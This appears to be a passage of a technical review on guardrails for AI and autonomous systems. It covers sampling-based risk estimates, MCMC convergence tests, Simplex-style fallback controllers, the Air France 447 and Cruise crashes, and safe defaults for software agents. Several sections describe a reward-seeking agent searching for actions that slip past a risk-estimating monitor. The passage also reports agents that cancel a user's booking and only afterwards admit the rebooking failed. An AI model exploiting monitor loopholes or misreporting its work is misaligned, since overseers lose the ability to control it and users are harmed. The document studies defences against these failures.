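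They suggest a different test, based on the average share of the total weight held by the draw with the largest weight. The sample counts as large enough if this average is below, say, 1%. They also give a counterexample. Suppose μ picks one of a million points at random, while the posterior puts half its probability on one special point and spreads the rest evenly. In 99.9% of cases, 1,000 draws all miss the special point. The weights are then equal, the ESS is at its maximum of 1,000, and the estimated probability of the special point is 0 instead of 50%. The average share of the largest weight is still only about 0.2%, so the sample passes the test.

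In this example a point's weight is either 0.5 or about 500,000, so log ρ(Y) is never near its average and e^L is only 500. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition that also covers such cases. It uses the ratio of a typical harmful case's probability under the posterior given harm to its probability under the sampling distribution. The estimate becomes accurate, relative to the true risk, if and only if the number of draws grows much larger than this ratio. If the special point is the harmful one, the ratio is a million, so both 500 and 1,000 draws are far too few.

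Using the same convenient distribution inside a Markov chain has the same problem. The independence Metropolis-Hastings algorithm draws every proposal from a fixed distribution, such as a neural network's posterior, and accepts or rejects it. *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* proves that the algorithm also takes roughly e^L steps when log ρ(Y) stays close to L. If the plant's network gives the faulty sensor a probability of 1 in 100,000 instead of 2%, 10,000 proposals have a 90% chance of never including it.

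### Deciding whether a chain has converged

Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010) show in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* that no fast test is likely to work for every chain, even if it examines the sampler's code as well as its output. The test is given a circuit that calculates the chain's next state from its current state and some random bits. It must distinguish a chain that is within 1/4 − δ of its target in total variation distance before step t from one that is still more than 1/4 + δ away at step ct, where c is at least 1. Either answer is acceptable for chains in between.

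| Problem | What the test must handle | Hardness | Upper limit on difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GapPolyTestConvergenceWithStart | One given starting state, with a known limit on the mixing time | SZK-hard | In AM ∩ coAM |
| GapPolyTestConvergence | Every starting state, with a known limit on the mixing time | coNP-hard | In coAM |
| GapTestConvergence | Every starting state, with no limit on the mixing time | PSPACE-hard | In PSPACE, so PSPACE-complete |

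The mixing time is the number of steps the chain needs, from the worst starting state, to get within 1/4 of its stationary distribution in total variation distance. SZK, or statistical zero knowledge, contains problems where a powerful prover can convince a checker of the answer without revealing anything else. In coNP, every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. AM contains problems where a prover can establish a "yes" answer in a brief exchange with a checker that uses random numbers, and coAM is the equivalent for "no" answers. Researchers believe no polynomial-time algorithm can solve SZK-hard, coNP-hard or PSPACE-hard problems.

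The known limit on the mixing time, t_max, makes the task easier, but not easy enough. With a given starting state, the problem is SZK-hard whenever

c < (t_max / 4t) × ln(2 / (1 + 4δ))

Suppose a chain is certain to mix within a million steps. With δ = 1/8 and t = 1,000, c can be as large as 71. It is therefore hard to decide whether the chain is within 1/8 of its target by step 1,000 or still more than 3/8 away at step 70,000.

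These results concern the worst case over all chains that a circuit can describe. Mathematicians have proved limits on the mixing time for particular chains, though Bhatnagar and colleagues say the limits are often too crude to use. A plant with one fixed program could benefit from such a proof, but a system that writes a new program for each situation would need a new proof each time.

### Rerunning the inference and searching for actions

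Repeating the inference until it passes can make a useful check almost worthless. Suppose each of the plant's four chains has a 20% chance of starting in the faulty-sensor explanation, otherwise starts in the rising-demand one, and never crosses between them. All four agree on rising demand in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of runs, and on the faulty sensor in only 0.16%. In the other 59% they disagree, R-hat is high and the plant holds its old dose. If the software instead reruns the chains until they agree, they eventually agree on rising demand 99.6% of the time, and the plant raises the dose in almost every such hour.

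Cowles, Roberts and Rosenthal (1997) derive the general rule in *Possible biases induced by MCMC convergence diagnostics*. If f is the probability density of one batch's average, and the software stops when two independent batches agree closely, the density of the result is roughly proportional to f², or to fᵏ if k batches must agree. At the plant, k is 4, so odds of 4 to 1 in favour of rising demand become 256 to 1.

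This bias affects even a perfect sampler. Cowles and colleagues started 300 chains from the exact posterior, so no early draws needed discarding. They applied four versions of a standard diagnostic, which compares the start of a chain with its end, and discarded early draws until each chain passed. This shortened 41 to 49 of the chains, depending on the version. In those chains, the mean squared error of one estimate rose by 33% to 125%.

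Their remedy is to use pilot chains to decide how many early draws to discard, then base the estimate on a fresh run that discards exactly that many. For the plant, this would mean one final run whose result counts, whatever it is. Escalation needs similar care, because each stage gives a wrong posterior another chance to pass. If each of three stages would pass it 5% of the time, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 15%.

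An agent that searches for actions creates a similar problem without repeating anything. Suppose the guardrail uses 1,000 fresh draws for each proposal, and the agent proposes ten actions that each do harm 1 time in 1,000. Each action has a 37% chance of producing no harmful draws and therefore passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 99%. With 30,000 draws, an action at twice the plant's limit passes only 0.25% of the time, but an agent that tries 1,000 such actions still has a 92% chance of finding one that passes.

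Designers can correct for this by taking more draws if the errors are random. Dividing the 5% chance of error among 1,000 actions raises the number of draws for each from 30,000 to about 99,000. A million actions would take about 168,000 draws each. But no number of draws corrects a systematic error, such as a missed explanation that makes the same dangerous action look safe every time. An agent that learns from the guardrail's decisions could come to favour such actions.

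Bengio and colleagues simulated a game in which an agent chooses among ten actions, and any reward above a threshold causes an explosion, which counts as harm. One of their guardrails uses the highest risk predicted by any theory with enough posterior weight. When they required a lot of weight, so that few theories counted, the guardrail still overestimated the risk of many actions. But those were the less dangerous actions, and for actions with a true risk of 50%, its estimates were usually too low. Average accuracy over all actions is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on the actions that a reward-seeking agent will choose. They say that ensuring an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator is an open problem.

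The guardrail can also let the agent choose one action and then test it with a fresh estimate, made from draws that played no part in the choice. If the action fails, the system must abstain, because testing the agent's next choice would continue the search. This removes the effect of lucky draws but not any systematic error.

### What the remedies assume

Vehtari and colleagues advise starting the chains from diverse points, which makes a disagreement more likely to appear. This assumes that each explanation that matters has at least one chain that starts in it or can reach it. *The MCMC convergence graph* (Gu, Lakatos and Hamis, 2026) suggests drawing starting points from a broad prior. But the plant's prior gives the faulty sensor a probability of only 0.1%, so 100 starting points drawn from it would all miss that explanation about 90% of the time. It would be better to start at least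 one chain in each explanation on the engineers' list.

Starting a chain in the faulty-sensor explanation shows that the explanation exists, but not how probable it is. The chain may stay there whether the true probability is 2% or 2 in a million. R-hat is high in both cases, so the plant would hold its old dose even when the higher one is safe. Gu and colleagues calculate R-hat for every pair of chains and group those that agree, but they warn against treating each group's share of the chains as a posterior probability. On a distribution with two equally probable clusters, their eight chains split five to three.

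Aiming the sampler at harmful outcomes greatly reduces the number of draws needed, as in the earlier example of oversampling the faulty sensor, but the sampler must cover every important cause of harm. Suppose half the risk comes from a stuck valve that the aimed sampler almost never draws. The estimate then settles at half the true risk, with a small standard error. Beh and colleagues prove that importance sampling can fail at a sample size where ordinary draws succeed, if the sampler makes harm much rarer than it is under the original distribution. Taking some draws from the original distribution protects against this, although they may still miss a very rare harm.

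Stopping rules with proven error bounds replace an arbitrary threshold with a calculated one. Vats and Knudson show that, for m chains,

R-hat ≈ √(1 + m/ESS)

With four chains, the old threshold of 1.1 corresponds to an ESS of 19, and 1.01 to about 200. Their rule instead runs the chains until the ESS is large enough for the precision the user wants. A 95% confidence interval one tenth as wide as the posterior's standard deviation requires an ESS of 1,537. Intervals from this rule have the right coverage in the limit of long chains, if a central limit theorem holds. But chains of any finite length may have missed a cluster, and the five trapped chains in their example passed the rule.

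Stronger certificates bound how long a chain needs to converge. *Self-Certifying Transport MCMC via Dual Spectral-Gap Certificates* (2026) calculates such a bound for chains whose proposals come from a trained model. The statistical error in the calculation shrinks as 1/√n for n draws, regardless of dimension. The certificate covers the proposals' behaviour only on a core region, so a rare explanation outside that region would need a separate argument. *MCMC Can See Can't See* also gives an upper bound on the remaining error that holds whenever the user stops, but the user must first supply limits on the form the error can take. Tools such as GuBPI bound the posterior itself and need no assumption about where a chain has been, but they can handle only small programs.

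Checking the result with a separate method assumes that the two methods do not fail together. A network and a sampler that each miss the faulty sensor in 5% of hours would both miss it in only 0.25% of hours if their failures were independent, but in 5% if they failed for the same reason. Li and colleagues start the Markov chains in the last stage of their cascade from the network's own draws, which makes them converge faster. But if the network has missed the faulty sensor, every chain starts in the wrong place. A designer could start some of the chains independently of the network, but the answer would take longer. All the stages also run the same program, so if that program lacks the right explanation, they can all lead to the same harmful dose.

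## What makes a fallback controller safe?

When a check catches bad inference, the outcome depends on the fallback, which has to start from whatever situation the main controller has created. It may take over too late, just as perfect brakes can't save a speeding car that is a metre from a wall. Control engineers have worked on this problem since the 1990s, and they usually let an unverified controller act only while a trusted one could still bring the system back to safety.

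### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha described this solution, the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 paper on using simplicity to control complexity. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. An advanced but unverified controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine. A decision module monitors the machine and, when necessary, gives control to a baseline controller that is less capable but simple enough to verify.

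In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides on Sha's paper, Foo illustrates the idea with a program that sorts a list. If engineers have verified a slow sorting routine but not a fast one, the program can run the fast one first and pass its output to the slow one, which corrects anything still out of order. Foo also mentions the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated new flight controller and a second one based on the older 747's. Unlike a badly sorted list, which the program can correct at any time, a badly controlled aircraft may soon be impossible to recover.

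The decision module therefore has to switch while the state is recoverable, meaning the baseline controller can still keep the system safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes recoverable states from those that are merely allowed. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in an allowed state because it has not hit anything, but it can't stop in time.

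Suppose a car travels towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. The decision module runs ten times a second, so the car covers 2 metres between decisions. A module that checks only whether the next state is allowed will let the car drive on until it is 2 metres from the wall. The car then brakes, but hits the wall at 19.2 metres per second. A correct module checks whether the car could still stop after driving on for one more step, so it brakes once the distance falls below 27 metres.

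In general, the recoverable states form a set S inside the set A of allowed states, such that

if x(t₀) is in S, then x(t) is in S for all t ≥ t₀

when the baseline controller is in charge. S depends on that controller, so weaker brakes mean a smaller S. Finding this region is a key step in designing the switch, as Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, point out. When the equations of motion and the limits are linear, engineers can calculate an ellipsoid that fits inside the limits and that the baseline controller never lets the state leave. The module switches at the edge of the ellipsoid. Foo notes that chemical processes often lack a precise model, so engineers may have to map the region by experiment. That would probably apply to the water plant, and an experimental map covers only the conditions that somebody has tried.

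A system of this general kind saved an F-16 in May 2016. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a student pilot passed out in a tight turn and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The automatic system predicted a collision with the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft at a height of less than 3,000 feet. The manoeuvre was fixed in advance and did not require the pilot to be conscious.

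### Black-Box Simplex

The original architecture needs a baseline controller that engineers have proved safe beforehand. For nonlinear systems there is no direct way to construct one, according to Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. Their alternative works even if the baseline controller is unverified too, because the decision module checks its plans while the system runs. The module always keeps one checked plan in storage, and that plan is the fallback. Each cycle has five steps:

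1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller writes a plan that begins with this command and then tries to reach safety.
3. The decision module checks whether the plan is permanently safe. If so, the new plan replaces the stored one. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the module keeps the stored plan.
4. The module sends the first command of the stored plan to the machine and deletes it from the plan, unless only one command is left. In that case it keeps the command and repeats it.
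5. The machine moves to its next state.

A plan is permanently safe if the machine can carry out all its commands in order, then repeat the last one forever, without ever leaving the allowed states. This must hold for every disturbance, such as a gust of wind, in a set W that the designers fix in advance. In symbols, with f for the model of the machine, u for a command and w for a disturbance, the states follow

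x₍ᵢ₊₁₎ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ, wᵢ)

and every one of them has to be in A, whichever values in W the disturbances take.

In the braking example, the car is 28 metres from the wall when the advanced controller proposes to keep driving. The baseline controller's plan is to drive for one step, brake to a stop and keep the brakes on. The car would begin to brake at 26 metres and stop 1 metre from the wall, so the module accepts the plan and the car drives on. At 26 metres the advanced controller again proposes to keep driving. Braking would now begin at 24 metres, which is too late, so the module rejects the new plan. The car follows the rest of the stored plan, braking immediately and stopping 1 metre from the wall.

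The proof of safety is by induction. The system starts with a permanently safe plan in storage. Suppose the stored plan is permanently safe at some later step. The module either keeps it or replaces it with another permanently safe plan, then carries out the first command. The rest of the plan is permanently safe from the new state, because the definition covers every state the plan leads to. Every state the system reaches is therefore allowed. The proof assumes that the module never accepts an unsafe plan, but it assumes nothing about either controller, so both can be arbitrarily bad.

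A decision module that rejected every plan would satisfy this theorem but be useless, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem, about transparency. It gives three conditions under which the machine always carries out the advanced controller's commands. Each proposed command must be recoverable, meaning a permanently safe plan exists after it. The baseline controller must find such a plan whenever there is one, and the decision module must accept every permanently safe plan. Real components do not fully meet the last two conditions, so the system will sometimes override a safe command.

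### Robots and F-16s

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in two sets of simulations. In one, robots start around a circle of radius 10 units, and each must reach the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units from the others. Both controllers plan by numerical optimisation, which the researchers cut short to make them unreliable. In the test with seven robots, at the eleventh step, the baseline controller produced a plan in which two paths crossed. The module rejected it, and the stored plan kept the robots apart. With twelve robots, the module fell back on stored plans ten times. All twelve still reached their targets, and the smallest distance between any two was 1.724 units.

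In the other set, groups of simulated F-16s flew towards the centre of a circle. The baseline controller used neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system for drones. That system handled one intruder at a time, and the researchers extended it to handle many. The decision module required a separation of 1,500 feet. The table shows the smallest distance between any two aircraft.

| Aircraft | Neural networks alone | Black-Box Simplex |
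|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone sent the aircraft on much wider detours. Black-Box Simplex intervened only as much as the limit required. With fifteen, the aircraft moved like traffic on a roundabout, although nobody had programmed that pattern. The initial stored plan had every aircraft fly in clockwise circles forever, so a permanently safe plan can keep the machine moving.

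A margin of half a foot is possible only because the same flight model both checked the plans and generated the flights. Real aircraft would need a wider margin because their flight would differ from the model. Computing speed could also be an obstacle. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the system made a decision every two seconds. In that time, one processor handling all fifteen aircraft in turn could simulate only about 7 seconds ahead, while a separate processor for each could simulate 110 seconds ahead. Speed was much less of a problem for the robots, whose checks took at most about 2 milliseconds on a laptop when they allowed for sensor error or outside disturbances.

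### When the inference is in doubt

Simplex was designed to handle faulty controllers, and its usual form assumes that the decision module has the current state and a good model. If doubtful inference triggers the fallback, the module may have neither. The fallback then has to meet three conditions.

- **Readiness.** A safe plan must exist before the doubt arises, because afterwards the system has no inference it can trust to make one.
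- **Endurance.** The plan must keep the system safe while a slower method reruns the inference or a person investigates.
- **Independence.** The plan's safety must not depend on the posterior in question.

Endurance depends on how long the new inference takes. If it takes one second, the car travels another 20 metres, so it can keep driving only if it is at least 45 metres from the wall. If it is closer, it has to brake while it waits. After half a second of braking, the car has slowed from 20 to 16 metres per second, and if the answer comes back then and the road is clear, it can speed up again. Black-Box Simplex allows this because the module returns control to the advanced controller as soon as a new plan passes.

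Independence is harder to achieve, because a bad posterior can corrupt the stored plan before anyone notices. Suppose the inference starts to fail at two o'clock and a trigger detects the failure at three. If the module used the posterior to check plans during that hour, the plan stored at three may be unsafe. The induction fails at the first plan that the module wrongly accepts, and rejecting the next plan does not restore it.

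The definition of permanent safety suggests a way around this, because it requires a plan to work for every disturbance in W, however improbable. The same can apply to explanations. With T for a list of explanations that engineers fix in advance, the test for a fallback plan is

max over τ in T of P(harm | plan, τ) ≤ limit

and the posterior does not appear in it. At the water plant, neither holding the old dose nor raising it passes this test, because each is too risky under one of the two explanations. But suppose the plant keeps a tank with four hours' supply of water that it treated and tested before the reading changed. Supplying the town from the tank is safe under either explanation. It would even be safe after a double-strength delivery, which the list leaves out.

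The tank has to be full before the inference comes into doubt, so the plant must not run it down in normal operation, even when doing so would save money. The tank also lasts only four hours, and the town always needs water, so by then the inference must have recovered or an operator must have taken over. Unlike parking a car, then, this plan is not permanently safe in Mehmood and colleagues' sense.

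The decision module also relies on a model of the machine. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that checking plans under uncertainty requires an accurate model, but consider this acceptable because traditional control theory requires one too. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees don't hold when the real system differs significantly from its model. If the road is wet and the brakes are half as strong, the car that started braking at 26 metres hits the wall at 13.9 metres per second, even though its plan passed every check.

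For this reason, the backup in the guaranteed-safe framework of Dalrymple and colleagues uses weaker assumptions about the environment than the main system does. The main controller could plan for a dry road, while the module checks the fallback as if the road were wet. The car would brake at 52 metres instead of 27, so it would stop in time on either surface but brake earlier than necessary on a dry one. Black-Box Simplex could also work this way, with a larger set W, but its proof does not require it. W still has to include whatever actually happens, and no set includes every possibility.

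### Planning without the doubtful sensor

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a method that comes close to meeting all three conditions. The robot in the paper uses a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. The network can fail on unfamiliar images, but the robot also has other measurements, such as its speed, that the method assumes are always accurate.

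Their central concept is a recovery set, a set of safe states that the robot can remain in using only those other measurements. For a delivery drone, one such set consists of states where it is on the ground, away from roads, with its motors off, because it does not need a camera to avoid collisions there.

At every step, the controller calculates two plans. One pursues the task, and the other reaches a recovery set within a fixed number of steps without using the camera. Both begin with the same command, so if the camera fails after that command, the robot can continue with the second plan. The second plan must work for every disturbance and every error in the estimated position up to a chosen bound. If no such plan exists, the robot is not allowed to take the step, so the need for a fallback changes its behavior even when nothing is wrong.

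In one simulation, a drone had to cross a busy road. The controller kept a landing site on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only once it had found a route to a landing site on the far side. A comparison controller looked for a landing site only after its vision had failed, and came down on the road.

The fallback plan starts from the last position estimate, so the proof requires an alarm no later than the first moment at which the error exceeds the bound. Sinha and colleagues set the alarm threshold with conformal methods, using recorded runs in which the true errors are known. With n for the number of runs that contained a failure and δ for the chosen risk, they prove that

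P(safe throughout the run) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − TV

where TV is the total variation distance between the conditions at the first failure in the recorded runs and in real use. It is zero if the environment stays the same and the recorded runs use the same controller with an alarm that never misses. Otherwise its size is generally unknown.

The test of the full system used a simulated aircraft that had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line while taxiing along a runway. The network was trained on 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings, and failed badly in rain or snow. The fallback was to brake to a stop. After 100 calibration runs, the aircraft never crossed the limit in 900 test runs with a permitted risk of 10%. Over 80% of the runs that the alarm stopped would otherwise have failed. False alarms were close to zero even at a permitted risk of 5%.

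Much lower risks would require many more recorded failures. Suppose the inference at the water plant fails in one hour out of 50, and every failure that the monitor misses causes harm. To limit harm to at most one hour in 10,000, the monitor may miss at most one failure in 200. Setting a useful threshold would therefore require at least 200 recorded failures. Collecting them would take about 14 months, and somebody would have to recognise each one.

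The method also fails if the fallback shares a faulty sensor with the main controller. The system cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, so a false alarm ends the task.

### Whole missions and foundation models

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) extends these designs beyond preventing crashes. Tsai and Hariri simulated a car whose planner sometimes issues commands that are safe on the road but ruin the mission, for example by skipping a required checkpoint, entering a restricted area or using too much fuel. A Simplex system that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no protection. With a monitor that also predicted whether the mission could still succeed, the car completed 73%.

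Predicting further ahead helped, as in the braking example. The success rate was 52% when the monitor predicted one step ahead, 54% with two steps and 72% with four, but eight steps added almost nothing. With short predictions, the monitor activated the fallback about three times as often, but still too late.

Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 missions that failed even though the monitor had activated the fallback, which was to stay in lane and slow down. Dense traffic was a factor in 21 of them. The monitor had detected the problem in good time in 21 of the 30, so most were failures of readiness. It predicted the results of the planner's command and substituted the fallback if they were bad, but it never predicted the results of the fallback. Black-Box Simplex avoids this by approving a command only together with a checked plan for what comes after.

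Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a Simplex layer for machines that use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. They separate capability from authority. The foundation model can help to perceive, reason and plan, but its decisions reach the machine only while a monitor confirms that the conditions for trusting them still hold. Otherwise a verified controller takes over, and might brake, hover or limit the speed. (Software agents have no obvious equivalent of braking, a problem for the next section.)

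This research agenda reports no test of the complete system. Independence may be the hardest condition for the system to meet. The monitor would read a symbolic world model, an explicit description of the objects around the machine and how they relate, which a foundation model would help to build. If a pedestrian is missing from that description, both the monitor and the verified controller could overlook her. Zheng and colleagues accept that perception errors carry over into the description. They want components to report "unknown" when they are too uncertain, but this helps only if the components can detect their own uncertainty.

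### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. At 02:10:05, the speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected.

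The trigger worked. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system reacted as designed when it rejected the unreliable data, switched off the autopilot and automatic thrust, and changed to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres. The fallback was the crew. The captain had left the cockpit a few minutes earlier, and the two copilots had to fly by hand with airspeed readings they couldn't trust.

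The pilots' control inputs destabilised the aircraft. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* says that the aircraft left the range of conditions in which it could fly safely less than one minute after the autopilot disconnected. When the captain returned, about 90 seconds after the disconnection, the aircraft was already in a stall, with too little lift from its wings. A stall warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but BEA concludes that the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the first bad readings.

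The endurance condition was not met in the accident, because nothing kept the aircraft safe while the crew worked out what was wrong. A procedure for unreliable airspeed existed, and the aircraft was in normal cruise when the autopilot disconnected, so there was probably still time to recover. But the crew had to identify the problem before they could choose the procedure. In effect, the fallback for a failed inference was a second inference, made by two people who, according to AVweb, had no training in flying by hand at high altitude or with doubtful airspeed readings. An automatic fallback could perhaps have held a fixed pitch and engine thrust for a few minutes, since neither depends on knowing the airspeed.

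The crew was also less ready to take over than it seemed. A baseline controller in a Simplex system must be able to recover from the states in which it takes over, and nobody had shown that this crew could. The F-16's automatic recovery didn't have this gap, because the same system detected the danger and flew the manoeuvre.

### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless car. The driverless car hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with a state regulator. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from that report and a technical analysis by the consultancy Exponent.

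| Time from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.0 seconds | The car loses track of the pedestrian, then detects her only intermittently |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 miles per hour and wrongly registers a side impact |
| 0.23 seconds | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 seconds | The car stops |
| 1.83 seconds | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote operators connect |
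| 5.8 seconds | Wheel slip triggers a mode that slows the car to a stop |
| 8.8 seconds | The car stops for good |

The fallback was to pull over. The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term refers only to a stable stop, and that the risk does not have to be minimal. Mehmood and colleagues use pulling over as an example of a plan that could be safe for an autonomous car. This is often safe, since a car at the kerb is less likely to cause another crash than one in a traffic lane, but here it was disastrous because a person was under the car.

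The fallback failed the independence condition because the car chose between pulling over and staying put using its own account of the collision, which was wrong. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's finding that the car wrongly identified where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. Together, these three errors led it to drive on instead of making an emergency stop.

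The car could have chosen a safe action without determining which explanation of the collision was right. If it had only suffered a side impact, staying put would have blocked a lane for a few minutes, but if someone was underneath, moving could kill her. Comparing the worst outcome of each action across both explanations would have favoured staying put, however low the probability assigned to someone being underneath. The car was also already stationary, so moving meant leaving a fairly safe state for one that was safe only if the posterior was right.

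A longer stop would also have helped, because the car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping, before its remote operators had connected. Koopman argues that it should at least have needed their approval to move, because it had recently tracked a pedestrian close by, probably hit her and then lost track of her. One of its cameras showed her legs throughout, but the software never classified them as part of a person.

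The car eventually stopped after her body resisted its motion and the left front wheel began to spin. The software responded to the wheel slip, which it could measure without recognising her or identifying the cause. Koopman notes that without this response, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

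## Is there a safe default for open-ended actions?

A car can brake, and the water plant can supply the town from a full tank for four hours. Software agents, which use a language model to book travel, edit records or send payments, often have no obvious safe default like these. Engineers can calculate in advance where a braking car will stop, but they can't list every situation that an agent with access to someone's email, calendar and bank account might leave behind when it stops.

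Suppose a traveller with a ticket for a 9:00 flight asks an agent to move her to the 13:00 flight. The agent cancels the 9:00 ticket, finds that the 13:00 flight is full, and stops, leaving her with no flight. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models made this kind of mistake and only then told the user that the rebooking had failed.

### Seven possible defaults

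A universal default would have to be safe in every state where the agent might need it, and for as long as the agent remains unsure. Refusing the task at the outset comes closest, because it leaves everything as it was when the request arrived. If the traveller asks on Tuesday, she loses a few minutes and can change the flight herself. But a refusal may cost her the fare if she asks ten minutes before free changes end and then boards a train with no signal. Refusing at the outset is also no longer possible once the agent has started the task.

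When a system is already running, doing nothing lets the current course of events continue. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to evaluate AI advice to the operators of chemical plants. It accepts "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as valid actions when the evidence is poor, but checks them like any other proposal. If a reactor has lost its cooling, advice to wait for a better reading can lead to the same disaster as bad advice. Each plant's profile can therefore define when a delay counts as unsafe. The profile also sets a minimum period for checking the consequences, so the AI system can't exclude later harm by shortening it.

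Stopping mid-task is only as safe as the state the task is left in. A four-step task has three intermediate states, which somebody could check by hand. But an agent working on five such tasks at once, each with zero to four steps completed, can be in any of 5⁵, or 3,125, combined states, and the tasks may interact, for instance by drawing on the same credit limit.

The agent can undo its work only if every step can be reversed, there is enough time to reverse it, and the earlier state is still good. Another passenger may buy the traveller's old seat within minutes of the cancellation, and once someone has read an email, no command can undo that. Undoing the work also takes new actions, which may make things worse if the agent chooses them with the inference that has just failed.

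An agent could instead restrict itself to reading. In Liu and colleagues' simulated environments, 365 of the 541 tools only look something up or check it, and the other 176 change something. Looking up a flight doesn't leave anyone stranded, but a search can disclose a confidential plan to whoever runs the service. An agent that switches to only reading also can't repair a bad state it has already created.

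Allowing reversible actions as well would give the agent more options, but it is hard to say which actions are reversible. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which a simulated agent has to push a box out of its way. If the agent pushes the box sideways, it can push it back, but it then ends up on the other side of the box. Strictly speaking, it can't restore the original state, just as it couldn't if it had wedged the box in a corner for good. A penalty for making the earlier state unreachable was the same in both cases, so the agent took the shorter route and wedged the box. A rule that allows reversible actions therefore has to specify which differences from the original state matter.

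Asking a person hands over the decision but, as with Air France 447, does not keep things safe until the person decides. A traveller may be asleep or on a plane when the question arrives. Asking is therefore a safe default only if it is paired with another fallback that is safe until the answer comes, and only if the person knows enough to answer well.

### The argument against a universal default

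All seven candidates fail in some situations, and we have a general reason to expect that any other would too. Suppose an agent receives a message at 17:50 asking it to cancel tonight's hotel room, and free cancellation ends at 18:00. The message may be genuine, or a colleague may have sent it about a different trip. The agent asks, but nobody replies.

| | The message is genuine | The message is about another trip |
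|---|---|---|
| Cancel the room | No harm | The traveller has nowhere to sleep |
| Do nothing | The hotel charges her $200 | No harm |

Each situation has a safe action, but neither action is safe in both. In general, with A for the available actions, including doing nothing, and W for the worlds that the agent cannot rule out, there is no safe default if

for every a in A there is a w in W such that harm(a, w) > limit

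Choosing at random does not provide a safe default. If the agent cancels with probability q, the chance of harm is 1 − q when the message is genuine and q when it isn't, so one of the two is always at least 1/2. With a reliable posterior, the agent could act on whichever case is more probable, but it needs a default because its posterior is in doubt.

The conclusion depends heavily on which worlds W contains. If W contained every conceivable world, no action would be safe, since even the water in the plant's tank might have been poisoned overnight. The argument is convincing only for worlds that the engineers have some reason to include, and if they include only a few, a safe action may exist. The conclusion also depends on where the limit is set. A designer who counts a $200 charge as tolerable and a night without a room as harm can make "do nothing" the default for hotel cancellations,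 though not for the traveller's cancelled flight.

The argument can also fail in a particular case when more actions are available. If the hotel offers to extend free cancellation until midnight for $15, buying the extension limits the loss to $15 in either world for the next six hours. Like the tank at the water plant, this option exists only because someone arranged it beforehand. The argument rules out a single default that is safe in every state, but designers can still provide a safe default for many states.

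Methods that fall back on a fixed action also have this problem. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) make an agent more cautious after each bad outcome, until it always chooses a designated baseline such as deferring or doing nothing. Their guarantee on the long-run rate of harm assumes that sticking to the baseline is eventually safe. If the baseline does harm in 5% of cases, the method cannot guarantee a lower rate.

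### Counting only the harm that the system causes

One reply is that a safety specification need not forbid all harm, only harm that the system causes. The hotel's charge would have happened without the agent, so an agent that does nothing is not to blame for it. This suggests measuring

harm caused by a = harm if the system does a − harm if the system does nothing

When action a is to do nothing, the difference is zero in every world, so inaction is safe by definition. The guardrail Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2026 has the same structure, because it compares the log-odds of harm from releasing an answer with the log-odds of harm from withholding it.

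Researchers have studied this comparison most closely in work on side effects, which tries to stop a learning agent from doing damage that its reward function fails to mention. The agent receives its usual reward minus a penalty for changing the world. In the version from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, the penalty for taking action a in state s is

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

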